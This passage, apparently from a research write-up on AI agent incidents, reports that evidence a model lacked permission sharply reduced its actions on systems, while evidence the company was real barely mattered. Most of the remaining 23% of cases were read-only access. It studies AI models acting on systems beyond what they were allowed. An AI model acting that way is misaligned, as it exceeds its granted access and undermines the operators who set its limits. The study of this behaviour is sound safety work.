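Evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference, while evidence that the company was real made almost none. Most of the remaining 23% consisted of reading pages or data without changing anything. This suggests that deployers may benefit more from an explicit list of forbidden systems than from a reminder that the work is real. Activity logs alone could hardly have shown this difference, because sessions with a warning usually differ from those without one in many other ways.

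The result comes from one incident and one model, and Mythos 5 responded differently to changed evidence in its own incident.
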